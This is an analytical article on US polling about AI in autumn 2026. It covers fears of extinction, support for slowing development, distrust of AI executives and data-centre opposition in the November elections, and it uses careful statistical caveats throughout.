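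Supporters of both parties share the fear, but it is more common among Democrats. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the Politico poll, about 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high.

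### Did the warnings change minds?

Few of the autumn's poll questions had been asked before in the same words, so most can't be used to measure a change in opinion. One exception was a Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society. The share who thought the effect was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which The Straits Times described as the highest since the question was first asked in March.

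The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had about as many, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The rise of 3 points is smaller than that. If opinion hadn't moved at all, chance would still produce a gap of 3 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 12% of the time. The published margin of 3 points for a single poll is slightly more cautious than this formula and gives about 4.2 points for the change. Rounding adds some more doubt, since the true difference between the two samples could be anything from 2 to 4 points.

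Opinion may still have changed, since the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly 7 points. The record 39% is only weak evidence of a rise. If Reuters/Ipsos asked the question once a month from March to September, the last of the seven readings would be the highest one time in seven by chance alone. The August poll came after OpenAI's disclosure, so the comparison covers the September warnings but not the first reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

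Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When it asked again in late September, 53% did. The margin of error was 3.5 points in September and similar in March, so the change would have to be about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The share expecting more harm had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, so the question can register a shift in opinion.

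Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern in its yearly survey with Bentley University, which also predates the autumn. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Americans therefore seem to have become more negative about AI in the year before the warnings, and the warnings didn't visibly add to this.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats but rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The change of president during that period may well explain these opposite shifts. Quinnipiac could check for similar shifts in its own series by comparing the parties' answers in March and September.

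Other polls differ too much in their questions or pollsters to show a trend. *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (The Hill, 2023) reports that in May 2023 Quinnipiac found 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. People who were worried but hopeful had to pick one, whereas in 2026 they could say they were somewhat concerned. That difference may explain the entire rise from 54% to 73%. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a YouGov result from May. The figure in late September was lower, at 64%, but it came from a different pollster, so it isn't evidence that the hacking incidents reassured people.

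None of the repeated questions was about extinction. Someone could read Hubinger's estimate and double her own, yet expect the same from AI in daily life as she did in March. YouGov could have checked for a change in estimates of the risk by repeating its October 2025 question for Yahoo about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's question about survival can at least serve as a baseline for later polls.

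### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Whether or not the warnings changed anyone's mind, large numbers of Americans agreed with Amodei about the pace of development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, taken from 24 to 28 September. It can be set beside three others:

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
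|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Four options, including a slowdown and a stop until safety can be evaluated | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| Politico | Pause, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continue, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |

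Quinnipiac's poll offered both a slowdown and a stop, and more people chose the slowdown. Politico's offered only a pause, a continuation or "don't know", and 48% chose the pause. If the two samples held the same views, and everyone who wanted a stop would also choose a pause, that 48% would consist of the 30% who chose a stop in Quinnipiac's poll plus 18 points from people who would have preferred a slowdown. CBS News also concluded that Americans want AI development to slow but not stop.

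Quinnipiac's "stop" option lasts only until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety, so the 30% who chose it didn't necessarily support a permanent ban. There is also no sign of a surge in support since the pause letter of 2023, when Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported a pause. The questions are worded too differently to call the drop from 51% to 30% a decline in support.

Support was highest for a measure that sounds less drastic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The 86% is more convincing than most figures of this kind because respondents heard at least one drawback before they agreed.

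Trump stresses that slowing down would risk losing to China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. In the AP-NORC survey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans cared more about that competition than Democrats did, but similar shares of both parties wanted to prioritise human control.

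People could answer both questions without deciding whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't. Hardly anyone opposes developing AI responsibly, and many supporters of a fast American programme would call that programme the responsible option because they trust China less. The imaginary senator who favoured a treaty but opposed a national pause would reject slowing down alone, but would still have chosen safety in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

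Younger people were more critical of AI than older people. AP-NORC found more concern about AI among adults under 30 than among those 60 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Both surveys used random samples, and their results agree with Annenberg's from the summer. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite pattern among online volunteers, but that result now seems less reliable, at least as a guide to who dislikes AI.

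### Trusting the warning but not the executive

Some of the most prominent warnings in September came from people at AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% trusted them a lot.

Yet distrust didn't lead most people to dismiss what the executives said. In the Politico poll, about half thought that company heads sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful, a suspicion critics had also voiced about the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. If the two samples held the same views, at least a quarter of Americans distrust the executives but think their warnings are sincere. These views are compatible, since people can believe that executives are worried about AI without trusting them to handle the danger.

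In an earlier survey in May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of respondents thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also saw scientific and medical advances as an aim, so at least 49% named both these advances and power. This suggests that people distrust the companies more because they seem self-interested than because they seem useless.

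In the same survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, 2026). By October, two-thirds of the ABC sample said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. About half trusted neither party to handle it, roughly the same share as in April, before the White House accord of 29 September.

Such widespread distrust of both parties fits the idea that some people leave AI off their list of priorities because they feel helpless.

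### What the exit polls found

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a November exit poll of thousands of voters, in which more than half called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one in their community.

This result does not establish the conclusion in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), because a voter can call any number of issues major. CBS itself said that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) reports that 74% said the war in Iran was a crucial or major factor. Its conservative writer groups the top issues under four headings: the war, living costs, immigration enforcement and government corruption. Neither AI nor data centres is among them, though this is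 one commentator's reading and not a ranking by voters. Petrol and diesel prices were at or near record levels on election day, and he thinks many people disliked the war mainly because of what it cost them.

In the October poll, fewer than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as their most important issue, which is consistent with the exit poll. If everyone in a town ranks data centres third, behind petrol and corruption, they can all call the issue a major factor without anyone naming it as the most important.

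It is also hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but that would have happened even if nobody had voted on the issue, because large majorities of all voters opposed data centres and Democrats won. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a local data centre, but they still mostly voted Republican.

In a Hart Research poll released after the election, voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that published the result on 25 November, has an interest in showing politicians that the issue wins votes. The Democrats' lead on AI as a whole was only 7 points, 26% to 19%, in the ABC poll in October, and 2 points in AP-NORC's late-September poll. Those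 polls covered all adults and asked about AI in general, so the difference in questions may explain the gap as much as the sponsor's interest does.

### Why data centres say little about extinction

In the ABC poll, 72% of adults opposed a new data centre in their community and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, so at least 39% opposed a data centre without seeing a high risk of extinction. Among Republicans, 58% opposed a data centre and 24% saw a high risk, so at least 34% opposed one without seeing a high risk.

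Opposition to a data centre nearby (72%) was also a little higher than opposition to new ones anywhere in the country (66%). Fear of extinction can't easily explain that difference, because an AI that escaped human control would be just as dangerous wherever it was trained. Concern about noise, water use and electricity bills could explain it, because those effects depend on where the data centre is.

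An Associated Press poll published on 16 September, which Common Dreams quotes, found that about 60% supported limits on new data centres and worried about the effect on local water supplies and electricity prices. The share of Democrats who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment had risen from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds. CBS News also attributed opposition to data centres to concerns about the environment and local resources, though more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than thought it would be bad. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres "two distinct channels" of hostility to AI.

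In the exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Some opponents may reason that fewer data centres would slow progress towards dangerous systems. But "more harm than good" also covers lost jobs and cheating at school, so although the poll shows that people who dislike AI also tend to dislike data centres, it doesn't show that either view comes from fear of extinction.

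Pollsters could separate the motives by telling a random half of respondents that a proposed data centre would train advanced AI, and the other half that it would store films and family photographs. Both versions would give the same figures for noise, water and electricity. If opposition was equally strong in both groups, AI would have little to do with it. If the AI version was much less popular, pollsters would still have to ask why, because fear that AI might kill everyone would be only one possible reason.
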